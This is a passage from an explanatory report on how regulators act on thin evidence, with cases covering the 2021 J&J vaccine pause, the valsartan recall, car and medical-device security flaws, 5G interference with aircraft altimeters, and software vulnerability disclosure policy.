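The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use in February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended pausing its use after six women aged 18 to 48 developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. By then, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*).

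Six cases in 6.8 million doses is less than one in a million. To judge whether that was more than expected, officials needed the background rate, or how often such clots occur without the vaccine. The next day, the CDC's Tom Shimabukuro presented a "relatively crude analysis" in which clots in these veins appeared at least three times as common as expected among vaccinated women aged 20 to 50 (Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021)).

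The low platelets made the cases more suspicious. Johnson & Johnson's figures for women aged 18 to 34 imply about two clots of this type per million in any four weeks. Clots of this type combined with low platelets are much rarer. Finnish hospital registers for 2020 and early 2021 contain only 18 such cases, or 0.18 per million people in four weeks, according to *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*. At that rate, the 6.8 million vaccinated Americans would have had about one case in the four weeks after vaccination, and many of them had received their doses more recently than that. The comparison is rough, because the Finnish rate covers people of both sexes and all ages. But European doctors had also just described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

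The agencies had another reason to act quickly, because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. Even if the vaccine stayed in use, an announcement would help by telling doctors what to look for and how to treat the clots. A warning alone could have done that but would have attracted less attention.

The pause lasted ten days. By 21 April, physicians had confirmed 15 cases among about 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 7.0 cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women. Among women in their thirties, the rate was 11.8 per million.

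On 23 April the CDC's vaccine advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. According to a model the advisers had, resuming vaccination at half its earlier pace would, over six months, prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from Covid-19 and cause about 26 cases of the clotting syndrome.

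The benefit was much smaller for younger women. For every million of them vaccinated, the CDC expected the vaccine to prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths over a month, but it also expected seven cases of clotting. If one patient in five died, as in the first 15 cases, that would mean one or two deaths. The model compared the vaccine with no vaccination, but by then many Americans could choose the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. The CDC knew of no case of this syndrome after either, so a young woman who could easily get one of them had little reason to choose Johnson & Johnson's.

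American officials eventually came to the same view for nearly everyone. In December 2021 the CDC recommended the other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's, and in May 2022 the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's mainly to people who could not or would not take the others. The first six cases, which led to the pause, had therefore pointed to a real reaction.

### Did the pause damage trust?

Critics thought the pause would frighten people away from vaccination altogether. It did damage the reputation of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. MacNeil and colleagues cite polling in which the share of people willing to take it fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April.

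The largest estimate of wider harm comes from *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford University. Kohler modelled the vaccination campaign without the pause and concluded that 11 million more Americans would have had a first dose by mid-June. The shortfall affected every manufacturer's vaccine, and Kohler estimated that it could have caused as many as 500 additional deaths, far more than the number of clots the pause prevented.

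Most surveys did not find an effect that large. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a regular Census Bureau survey and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no evidence of an effect on people's intentions. But in the *Vaccine Monitor*, a poll for the health policy organisation KFF, 7% of unvaccinated adults said the news had made them less likely to want any Covid-19 vaccine.

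In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) tracked unvaccinated people before, during and after the pause. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This is hard to reconcile with a large loss of confidence. However, willing people leave the unvaccinated group when they get their dose, so the hesitant share can rise without anyone changing their mind.

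Kohler's estimate has a similar weakness, because it depends on how fast vaccination would otherwise have gone. The pause came just as supply was overtaking demand and the most willing people had already had their doses. A better comparison comes from Europe, where some countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) found no significant difference in later vaccination between the two groups. But people in every country heard the same alarming news, so this comparison would miss any loss of confidence that spread across borders.

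A PLOS Blogs review of 12 studies, *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, concludes that the two pauses had little or no effect on the use of other vaccines. It found too little research on trust in regulators to say whether the pauses had affected it. The review found clearer harm in South Africa, which also paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The country had no other vaccine in use, so its vaccination programme stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning. The pause did much less harm in the United States because other vaccines were available there.

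### An impurity with no known victims

In the summer of 2018, regulators in Europe and the United States announced recalls of valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, after the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai found an impurity called NDMA in its valsartan. NDMA causes cancer in laboratory animals and probably does so in people, but the regulators did not know of anyone who had developed cancer from the drug. The company had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, so patients might have been swallowing the impurity for up to six years.

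Cancer is common and takes years to develop, so no doctor would have had reason to connect one patient's tumour with a blood-pressure tablet. Officials therefore could not wait for reports of cancer, and relied on a calculation and a limit that drug regulators had agreed in international guidelines in 2014. Under those guidelines, an impurity that damages DNA should generally add no more than one case of cancer per 100,000 people who take it every day for life.

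Toxicologists turned that limit into a dose by starting with the daily dose of NDMA that causes tumours in half of a group of rats, about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so dividing the dose by 50,000 reduces the risk from one in two to one in 100,000. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, this gives 96 billionths of a gram a day.

Some of the recalled tablets contained about 20 millionths of a gram, roughly 200 times the limit. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer over their lifetimes. A simple calculation gives a similar result, since taking 200 times the limit for four years of a 70-year life carries about 11 or 12 times the permitted risk, or about one in 8,500. The EMA assumed longer exposure and estimated the risk at about one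 in 5,000.

Both estimates are well below the one-in-a-thousand risk that Justice Stevens, in the benzene case, thought a reasonable person might consider significant. But benzene was part of the industrial process that OSHA was regulating, whereas NDMA did nothing for patients and other manufacturers could supply valsartan without it. American law also treats a drug as adulterated if its maker has failed to control its quality properly, even if it has hurt no one. Regulators could therefore get the tablets off the market without first settling what the rat studies showed about the risk to patients.

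The recall also had risks. Stopping a blood-pressure drug suddenly can be more dangerous than taking a slightly contaminated one for a few more weeks, so the FDA told patients to continue until they had a replacement. In Ontario, researchers later found that emergency visits for high blood pressure rose after the recall. In 2019, when similar impurities threatened the supply of a related drug, losartan, the FDA temporarily allowed tablets that exceeded its limit for one impurity. Officials could use the limit to judge when the risk from contamination was large enough to matter, but they still had to compare it with the risk of a shortage.

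Later studies of patients in Denmark, Germany and France found no overall increase in cancer among people who had taken contaminated valsartan, though the German and French studies found slightly more liver cancer. These studies can't test the FDA's estimate of 12 extra cancers per 100,000 people, because about 40,000 of every 100,000 Americans develop cancer at some point and no study of this kind could detect such a small increase.

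### One vaccine, two decisions

European and American regulators can see much the same reports and still disagree. Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, was the first vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease that can cause months of joint pain. It contains a weakened live virus. In early 2025, during a large outbreak on the French island of Réunion, some older people became seriously ill after vaccination. By early May, regulators knew of 17 serious cases worldwide, two of them fatal, in people aged 62 to 89. Valneva had distributed about 80,000 doses.

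At first the European and American agencies responded similarly. EMA barred the vaccine for people aged 65 and over while it carried out a formal review, and the American agencies recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over. According to EMA's annual report, EudraVigilance played a central role in assessing the signal. In July EMA lifted the age limit but advised doctors to use the vaccine only when the risk of infection was significant. The FDA lifted its recommended pause in early August, with stronger warnings on the label.

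On 22 August, after learning of four more serious cases, the FDA suspended the American licence with immediate effect. It concluded that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks, and noted that Valneva had not yet completed the studies meant to confirm those benefits. The vaccine remained available in the EU. Valneva gave up its American licence in January 2026.

The two regulators reached different decisions partly because they were protecting people in different situations. Chikungunya was spreading on Réunion, which is part of the EU, and a vaccine could keep many older residents out of hospital. In the mainland United States, the disease was almost entirely a risk for travellers, who could take a rival vaccine that contained no live virus. Americans therefore lost little when Ixchiq was suspended, and the break-even rule requires less evidence for a measure that does little harm. This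 does not fully explain the FDA's change of mind, because the same was true when the agency lifted its pause two weeks earlier, and it then took only four new cases for the agency to move from a warning to a suspension.

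## Cars, medical devices and aircraft: acting on laboratory demonstrations

In the drug cases, patients had already fallen ill or swallowed a probable carcinogen. With cars, medical devices and aircraft, regulators have sometimes acted when the main evidence was a demonstration. They then have to judge how closely the demonstration resembled real conditions and, if the harm depends on an attacker, how hard it would be for someone else to repeat it.

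### A Jeep on the motorway

In July 2015, American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist from WIRED magazine was driving it on a motorway in St. Louis. They cut the power to the wheels from miles away, and later disabled the brakes while the car was moving slowly off the road. They got in through the entertainment system, which had its own mobile connection, and reached the driving controls from there.

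The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, already knew about the flaw. The researchers had given the company their work in advance, and it had written a fix, but owners had to download it themselves or ask a dealer, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. The company had not publicised the flaw or the fix. It moved much faster after WIRED published the story on 21 July. On 23 July it closed the route through the mobile network, and the next day it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, according to Krisher's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (2015). It knew of no injury, accident, complaint or warranty claim connected with hacking.

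The recall was formally voluntary, but Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cites a report that the government had pressed for it. The company had good reason not to resist, because it was about to accept a penalty of up to $105 million for mishandling earlier recalls. It maintained that it had found no defect and was acting out of "an abundance of caution". Yet its letter to owners, FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, stated that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". American rules require that wording, so the letter was not much of an admission. But recall law depends on whether a vehicle has a defect, and it wasn't obvious that a flaw no criminal had used should count as one.

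### When an unused flaw counts as a defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It usually proves a defect by counting failures. Under a 1975 court ruling, a part is defective if it fails a "significant number" of times in normal use. That number can be a small share of the total.

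Regulators cannot count failures caused by attacks that have not happened. NHTSA's lawyers reasoned that the agency needs a failure count only when it does not know why a part fails, and that once engineers have identified the cause, the defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

The agency must then show that the risk is unreasonable, and here it can consider future injuries. NHTSA relies on a 1977 ruling about General Motors carburettors that could set engines on fire. The judges held that even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries was too many from a clearly dangerous part. But nobody disputed that some of those carburettors would cause fires. A car that could be hacked is a harder case, because no one will be injured unless someone decides to attack it.

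NHTSA tried to deal with this in a draft bulletin the following April. To estimate the probability of an attack, NHTSA (2016) proposed to consider:

- how long ago someone discovered the flaw;
- how much expertise an attacker would need;
- whether knowledge of the system is public or restricted;
- how long an attacker's window of opportunity would last;
- whether the attack needs ordinary or highly specialised equipment.

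The agency did not require confirmed attacks, though they would strengthen its case. It considered hacking attempts foreseeable and wrote that remote access to the brakes, steering or accelerator might be enough to compel a recall.

In the Jeep case, these factors pointed in different directions. Fiat Chrysler stressed that the researchers had needed deep technical knowledge, long access to a vehicle and a lot of time, which suggests a low risk. But they used ordinary equipment, and the attack could work whenever the car was connected to the network. They were also due to present the details at a conference on 5 August. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker needs far less skill, so a July estimate of how many people could match Miller and Valasek would have been out of date within weeks.

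After some commenters asked for more work on cybersecurity, NHTSA (2016) dropped all five of the draft's factors from the final bulletin, issued in September, and left the subject to later guidance. The bulletin kept the rule that a software hazard with a known cause is a defect even if nothing has failed. NHTSA therefore had a clear legal basis for acting without incidents, but no agreed way to decide which flaws were serious enough to act on.

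The recall is easy to defend. It required a software update, and blocking the network route had already protected owners who never installed it. NHTSA also checked whether other carmakers' radios from the same supplier had the flaw, found none that did, and closed the inquiry in January 2016.

### A pump that hospitals were going to replace anyway

A week after the Jeep recall, the FDA gave hospitals similar advice about Hospira's Symbiq pump, which delivered drugs into patients' veins, but it had no software update to offer. Billy Rios, an independent researcher, had found that an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose, and Hospira confirmed this. According to *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity service, an attacker would need only medium skill, although no attack tool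 for the flaw was publicly known.

On 31 July 2015 the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch from the Symbiq pump to other pumps as soon as possible. It knew of no harm to patients or unauthorised access to a Symbiq in a health care setting (American Hospital Association, 2015). The FDA had never before advised hospitals to stop using a device because of a security flaw.

In May the FDA had let hospitals keep using another Hospira pump with security flaws, the LifeCare, as long as they took precautions. One difference was that Hospira was already retiring the Symbiq. It had decided to do so in 2013, for reasons unrelated to security, and planned to have the pump off the market by December 2015. Hospitals would soon have to replace it anyway, so the FDA was only asking them to do so a few months early, and even a small probability of harm could justify that.

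Hospitals could disconnect the pumps from the network in the meantime, but staff would then have to update each pump's drug library by hand, and CISA warned that they could easily make errors.

### An investor's claims about pacemakers

Miller, Valasek and Rios had no obvious financial interest in the share prices of the companies they embarrassed, but the people who made the first claims about St. Jude Medical's heart implants stood to profit if its share price fell. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had sold St. Jude's shares short, published a report claiming that attackers could make the implants malfunction or drain their batteries. MedSec, the security company that found the flaws, had taken them to Muddy Waters instead of to St. Jude, and its pay depended partly on the success of the trade.

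St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Independent researchers at the University of Michigan gave it some support. They reproduced the error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crashed implant, and found that the same messages appear when an implant on a laboratory bench is not connected to a heart. They concluded only that this evidence did not prove the claim, not that the devices were secure. In October 2016 a second security company, Bishop Fox, reported that it had carried out several of the attacks. But Muddy Waters's lawyers had hired it for the court case, so it was not disinterested either.

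The FDA did its own investigation and confirmed the flaws in January 2017. Abbott, which had by then bought St. Jude, released an update that month for the transmitter that patients keep at home. In April the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter, in which it faulted St. Jude for not taking proper account of security problems that an outside assessment had identified in 2014. The investor had been right that the devices were vulnerable and that St. Jude had neglected the problem.

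Muddy Waters's advice and predictions were much less reliable. It urged patients to unplug their home transmitters, but the FDA advised them to keep using the devices because doctors relied on them to detect heart problems. Muddy Waters also predicted that St. Jude could lose nearly half its revenue for about two years while it repaired its products, but the repair for the pacemakers was a software update that took three minutes.

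The FDA approved that update in August 2017 as a recall covering 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. An expert quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) called it the first cybersecurity recall of an implanted device. The FDA had confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could alter a pacemaker's commands, but it knew of no patient who had been harmed.

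The update carried a risk too. The notice, reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), gives the failure rates from St. Jude's earlier updates. In 0.003% of cases, the device stopped working completely, and in 0.023% it lost its settings. If all 465,000 patients had the update and the same rates applied, about 14 pacemakers would stop working completely and about 107 would lose their settings.

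For one patient, then, the chance of a complete failure was about one in 33,000. A failed update is less dangerous than an attack because it happens in a clinic, where staff can respond, so the update could be worth having even if the patient's risk of attack over the life of the device was lower than that. The FDA therefore left the decision to patients and their doctors at the next regular visit. It suggested that people who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat have the update somewhere with temporary pacing equipment. It advised against removing the devices because the danger from surgery was much more certain than the danger from hacking.

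### Judging exploitability instead of probability

In December 2016, between the Symbiq advice and the two pacemaker updates, the FDA published guidance on how manufacturers should judge flaws in devices already on sale. Manufacturers normally rate a hazard by its probability and severity. The FDA accepted that nobody could reliably estimate the probability of a deliberate attack, so it asked manufacturers to assess exploitability, or how easy the attack would be. They should consider, for instance, whether an attacker could work remotely, how complicated the attack is, whether it needs a user's help, and whether working attack code exists.

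The manufacturer then rates the possible injury on a scale from temporary discomfort to death, considering any protection already in place. A flaw that is hard to exploit and could cause only discomfort is a "controlled" risk, which a routine update can fix. One that is easy to exploit and could kill is "uncontrolled", and the manufacturer should deal with it quickly. The FDA set no exact boundary between the two and left manufacturers to justify their decisions.

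The guidance also encourages manufacturers to act quickly. A manufacturer that corrects a dangerous device must normally file a report with the FDA. Manufacturers must act on an uncontrolled security risk even if it has harmed no one, but the FDA does not insist on a report if they know of no death or serious injury, tell customers within 30 days, fix the flaw within 60 days and belong to a group that shares information about threats.

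Exploitability is easier to assess than probability but cannot fully replace it. An easy attack may never happen if no one gains from it, and a determined government may carry out a difficult one. Assessing exploitability is therefore most useful for cheap measures, where a rough ranking of flaws is enough. For a costly or dangerous measure, officials still have to compare the two risks, as they had to in the pacemaker decision.

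In 2019 the FDA recommended that patients with certain Medtronic insulin pumps replace them, but told patients with vulnerable Medtronic heart implants to continue using them as normal. The pumps are worn outside the body, so patients can change them without surgery.

The 2016 guidance is still in force, and Congress has since added requirements that apply before a device goes on sale. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023, the maker of a connected device must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws, show that it can supply updates, and list the device's software components. The FDA can now demand evidence that a new device is secure without waiting for a researcher to break into it. The agency issued its latest guidance on these applications in June 2025.

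FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists 18 alerts between 2013 and January 2025, and the agency knows of no injury or death from a security incident in any of these cases. Updates may have removed the danger, or criminals may have had easier ways to make money, such as locking a hospital's computers and demanding a ransom. The lack of known harm therefore does not show whether the alerts prevented attacks or were false alarms.

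### 5G signals and radio altimeters

Aircraft regulators had to deal with radio interference, a danger that needed no attacker. A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a weak radio signal off the ground. Pilots use it to land in fog, and automatic systems use it to warn of terrain and to reduce engine power before touchdown. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight to Amsterdam gave a false height during the approach. The automatic throttle cut the power, and nine people died in the crash. The accident showed that a wrong altimeter reading could contribute to a fatal crash, although radio interference did not cause this one.

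In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, opened frequencies between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz (GHz) to powerful 5G mobile signals. Altimeters use 4.2 to 4.4 GHz, and the FCC considered the gap wide enough to protect them.

Engineers working with Texas A&M University tested altimeters in a laboratory. They fed each one a simulated echo from the ground, added a simulated 5G signal, and increased the 5G signal's power until the altimeter gave a wrong height or none at all. RTCA, an aviation standards body, combined these results with models of 5G towers and flight paths. In October 2020 it reported a major risk of harmful interference to every type of civil aircraft. In the worst case for large airliners, the 5G signal was about 25 times stronger than the altimeters could safely tolerate.

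The telecoms industry objected that this worst case was unrealistic. RTCA had judged each class of aircraft by its most sensitive altimeter and combined several unfavourable conditions. CTIA, the industry's American trade association, also pointed out that nearly 40 countries already used 5G at similar frequencies without reported harm to aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) conceded in November 2021 that there were no proven reports of harmful interference abroad, but argued that other countries had taken precautions the United States had not. France, for example, had lower power limits, larger buffer zones around airports and antennas tilted away from flight paths.

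The lack of accidents abroad was weak evidence. The FAA estimates that very low visibility affects about 135,600 American take-offs and landings a year. If that many passed without an accident, we could rule out only accident rates above about one in 45,000 take-offs and landings. But aircraft designers have to make catastrophic failures rarer than one per billion flight hours. The lack of interference reports was better evidence, because false readings in clear weather should be far more common than crashes. Pilots may not notice or report all of them, though.

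On 7 December 2021 the FAA prohibited low-visibility landings that depended on the altimeter wherever it had issued a notice about 5G. The FAA can regulate aircraft but not mobile phone towers, so its restrictions applied to airlines. AT&T and Verizon, the main buyers in a roughly $81 billion auction of these frequencies, twice postponed their 5G launch, from 5 December to 19 January 2022. Two days before the new date, airline executives warned that the restrictions could disrupt more than 1,100 flights and 100,000 passengers in a single day. On 18 January the two companies agreed to leave some towers near airports switched off. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights, but the disruption was much smaller than the executives had feared. By the end of the month, the FAA had cleared about 90% of the American airline fleet for low-visibility landings at most airports with 5G nearby.

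A lasting settlement took another 18 months. Wireless companies operated at reduced power, or in some places delayed service by more than a year, while airlines paid for filters or new altimeters. By July 2023 AT&T, Verizon and 19 other licence-holders had promised to limit their signals until 2028, including those near 188 airports. These commitments now run to the end of 2030.

It is still unclear how dangerous unrestricted 5G would have been. By January 2023 the FAA had received more than 420 reports of altimeter problems near 5G transmitters. It attributed about 315 to other causes, but could not rule out 5G in about 100. None of them involved an accident. The wireless companies were limiting their signals throughout, so the reports don't show what would have happened at full power.

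### The 2026 altimeter rule

In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction more frequencies, even closer to those that altimeters use. This time the two agencies issued matching rules together in July 2026. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) requires large airlines to have altimeters that can withstand the new signals by 30 December 2030, one day before the new services may begin. Most other aircraft with altimeters have until 31 October 2034.

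The FAA based the standard on the worst site the FCC's rules allow, because it does not let safety at one airport offset danger at another. It assumed an aircraft might pass within 35 feet (11 metres) of a tower and added a safety margin. The new altimeters must withstand a neighbouring signal about eight times as strong as the strongest permitted at that distance. CTIA proposed a horizontal separation of 300 feet instead. The FAA refused, partly because helicopters may land close to antennas and because terrain warnings must work when an aircraft is somewhere it should not be.

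The FAA expects replacing civil altimeters to cost $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion, and the military's preliminary estimate for its tactical aircraft is $3 billion to $4 billion. The winners of the spectrum auction will pay for rebates to American civil operators. Foreign operators, including airlines, get no rebates and will bear about $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion of the cost. One member of the public questioned whether the rule was proportionate, since the existing limits had kept flights safe without new equipment. That objection is reasonable for the old frequencies but weaker for the new ones, because the FAA found that no altimeter now in use could tolerate them and the FCC's rules would let companies put towers under flight paths.

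### Realism and proportion

The Jeep test was the most realistic of these demonstrations, since it involved an ordinary car on a public road. Outsiders did little to check it before the recall. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), issued the same day as the recall, relied on WIRED's article for its description of the attack. But the manufacturer had the researchers' work and had already written a fix, which was strong confirmation because the company had every reason to deny the problem. Hospira's confirmation of the Symbiq flaw was convincing for the same reason. The pacemaker claims needed more checking because both sides had money at stake, and only the FDA's own review settled them.

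The altimeter tests were the least realistic, yet they led to by far the most expensive measures. This was partly justified, because a signal strong enough to mislead an altimeter can affect every similar aircraft that passes the tower, whereas a hacking demonstration does not show whether anyone will attack. The danger from interference depends on things engineers can measure, such as the power of real towers and the sensitivity of the altimeters in use.

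The American agencies made poor use of the time they had for measurements. RTCA's report appeared 14 months before the FAA's restrictions. The FAA asked in December 2020 for the auction to be postponed, but the agency that represents the government on radio spectrum did not pass the request to the FCC. Government engineers later measured working 5G equipment and found that it leaked very little power into the altimeters' own band, which suggested that the remaining problem was the altimeters' poor filtering of neighbouring signals. The FAA cleared most airliners in January 2022, once it could check their altimeters against the location and power of actual towers. It could have confined its restrictions to the aircraft and airports that needed them if the two industries had exchanged that information a year earlier.

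## Software flaws: when to disclose and when to order a fix

Regulators could deal with the Jeep, the Symbiq pump and the pacemakers one at a time, but ordinary software has too many flaws for that. In explaining its 2021 repair order, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted that the US government's database held more than 160,000 known flaws and that attackers had used fewer than 4% of them. Security officials therefore rely on general rules about when to tell the public about a flaw and how quickly organisations must fix it.

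### From discovery to patch

A zero-day is a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. Someone who finds one can report it to the maker, publish it, sell it or use it. If they report it, the maker has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, called a patch. Users are protected only once they install it.

In 2026 the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The response took two months (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). OpenAI has since proposed a standard procedure based on that response. Under this procedure, the software's maintainers build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it. They then give advance notice to organisations that can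 protect many others, such as hosting companies, and governments join the preparations. Advance notice protects more people on the day the fix comes out, but any recipient could leak the flaw.

By 21 October, PHP's maintainers had released a fix for flaws that could give attackers control of a web server without a password. By 27 October, attackers were using the flaws. CISA told federal agencies to deal with the problem by Thursday 29 October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

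Attackers can move this fast partly because they can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. People who have not yet installed the fix may then be in more danger than before its release.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

If only the finder and the maker know about a software flaw, publishing it before a fix exists helps attackers. But while the flaw stays secret, the maker has little reason to hurry, and someone else may find it. Security researchers therefore set a deadline, after which they publish the details whether or not a fix exists.

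Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about), made disclosure deadlines common. Google's researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting makers choose when to disclose a flaw (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before they were fixed, and one company was responding 40% faster than before.

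Publishing those 95 flaws could have helped attackers. Project Zero argued that the effect was small, because a report usually covers only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw. It also made exceptions, as with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors that stayed secret for 216 days because they were so hard to fix.

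The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports between researchers and software makers, gives makers 45 days before it publishes a flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* acknowledges that this deadline is hard for a large organisation to meet, and argues that a shorter one would not realistically help. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or wait longer if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

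Both organisations set these periods when finding and exploiting a flaw took skilled people a long time. In November 2026 Project Zero decided that AI had changed this. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers have the same advantage, so they are more likely to find a flaw while its maker is still fixing it.

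From 2021, Project Zero waited another 30 days after a fix before publishing details, so that users could install it. It has now dropped that delay because attackers can work out an attack from the fix almost immediately. It now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For now, the change gives makers that fix flaws quickly more time before publication, and slower makers less. Publication moves from day 77 to day 90 for a flaw fixed on day 47, and from day 113 to day 90 for one fixed on day 83.

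Software makers had warned Project Zero that moving straight to a 30-day deadline would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also thought some companies would give up on a deadline they considered impossible, and others would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones.

Three days later the AI developer Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, announced a faster change. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cites AI, and says that different models increasingly find the same flaws.

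| Organisation | Current deadline | Planned deadline | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

Anthropic will give makers less time to fix the worst flaws, while Project Zero does not vary its deadlines by severity. Silvanovich objects to varying them because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a severe one. That is true, but an attack that uses a severe flaw would do more harm. Project Zero can ignore severity because it reports only serious flaws.

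They also disagree about what to do after a fix comes out. Anthropic will hold back technical details for 30 days, a delay that Silvanovich thinks creates a false sense of secrecy. The PHP attacks, which came within a week of the fix, suggest that the delay offers little protection against capable attackers, though it may still slow less capable ones.

### When a government keeps a flaw to itself

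Disclosure deadlines matter only if the person who found the flaw wants it fixed. Intelligence agencies also search for zero-days and may prefer to keep them for spying or cyberattacks. But the same flaw that gives them access to foreign computers leaves their own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017.

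An agency that discovers a zero-day submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying. Officials from about ten departments and agencies then decide whether to tell the maker. They consider:

- how widely people use the product and how much damage an attack could do;
- how likely an adversary is to discover the flaw;
- whether the maker would fix it and users would install the fix;
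- how useful the flaw is for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement, and whether there is another way to achieve the same end;
- how secrecy could affect relations with companies and allied governments.

If the officials cannot agree, they vote. They must reconsider any flaw they keep secret every year. The White House said disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but it set no numerical threshold.

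The chance that an adversary will find the same flaw is particularly hard to estimate. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied about 200 zero-day attack tools from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who studied reports of flaws in browsers and phones, put the rate at 15% to 20%. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that someone else will find a flaw kept secret for five years is 25% at RAND's rate and 56% to 67% at the higher rates. Both studies predate AI tools for finding flaws, and Anthropic reports that independent discovery is becoming more common. Officials may therefore have kept flaws secret based on odds that no longer hold, and a yearly review may be too slow to correct this.

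An adversary can also steal the tool an agency uses to exploit a flaw. The NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before losing control of its attack tool. It warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

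The government has published few figures about its decisions. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. In its first public count under the 2017 rules, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, 10 of which officials had first considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it had kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses.

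Critics also object that the rules exempt flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private sellers. In 2016, under an earlier version of the process, the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It did not submit the method for review, saying it had not bought the technical details. Other agencies could avoid review in the same way.

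Supporters of keeping some flaws secret reply that other governments do so too, and that the intelligence gained from them may prevent attacks. They can also point out that disclosure protects only people who install the fix. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released one.

### Waiting for the first attack

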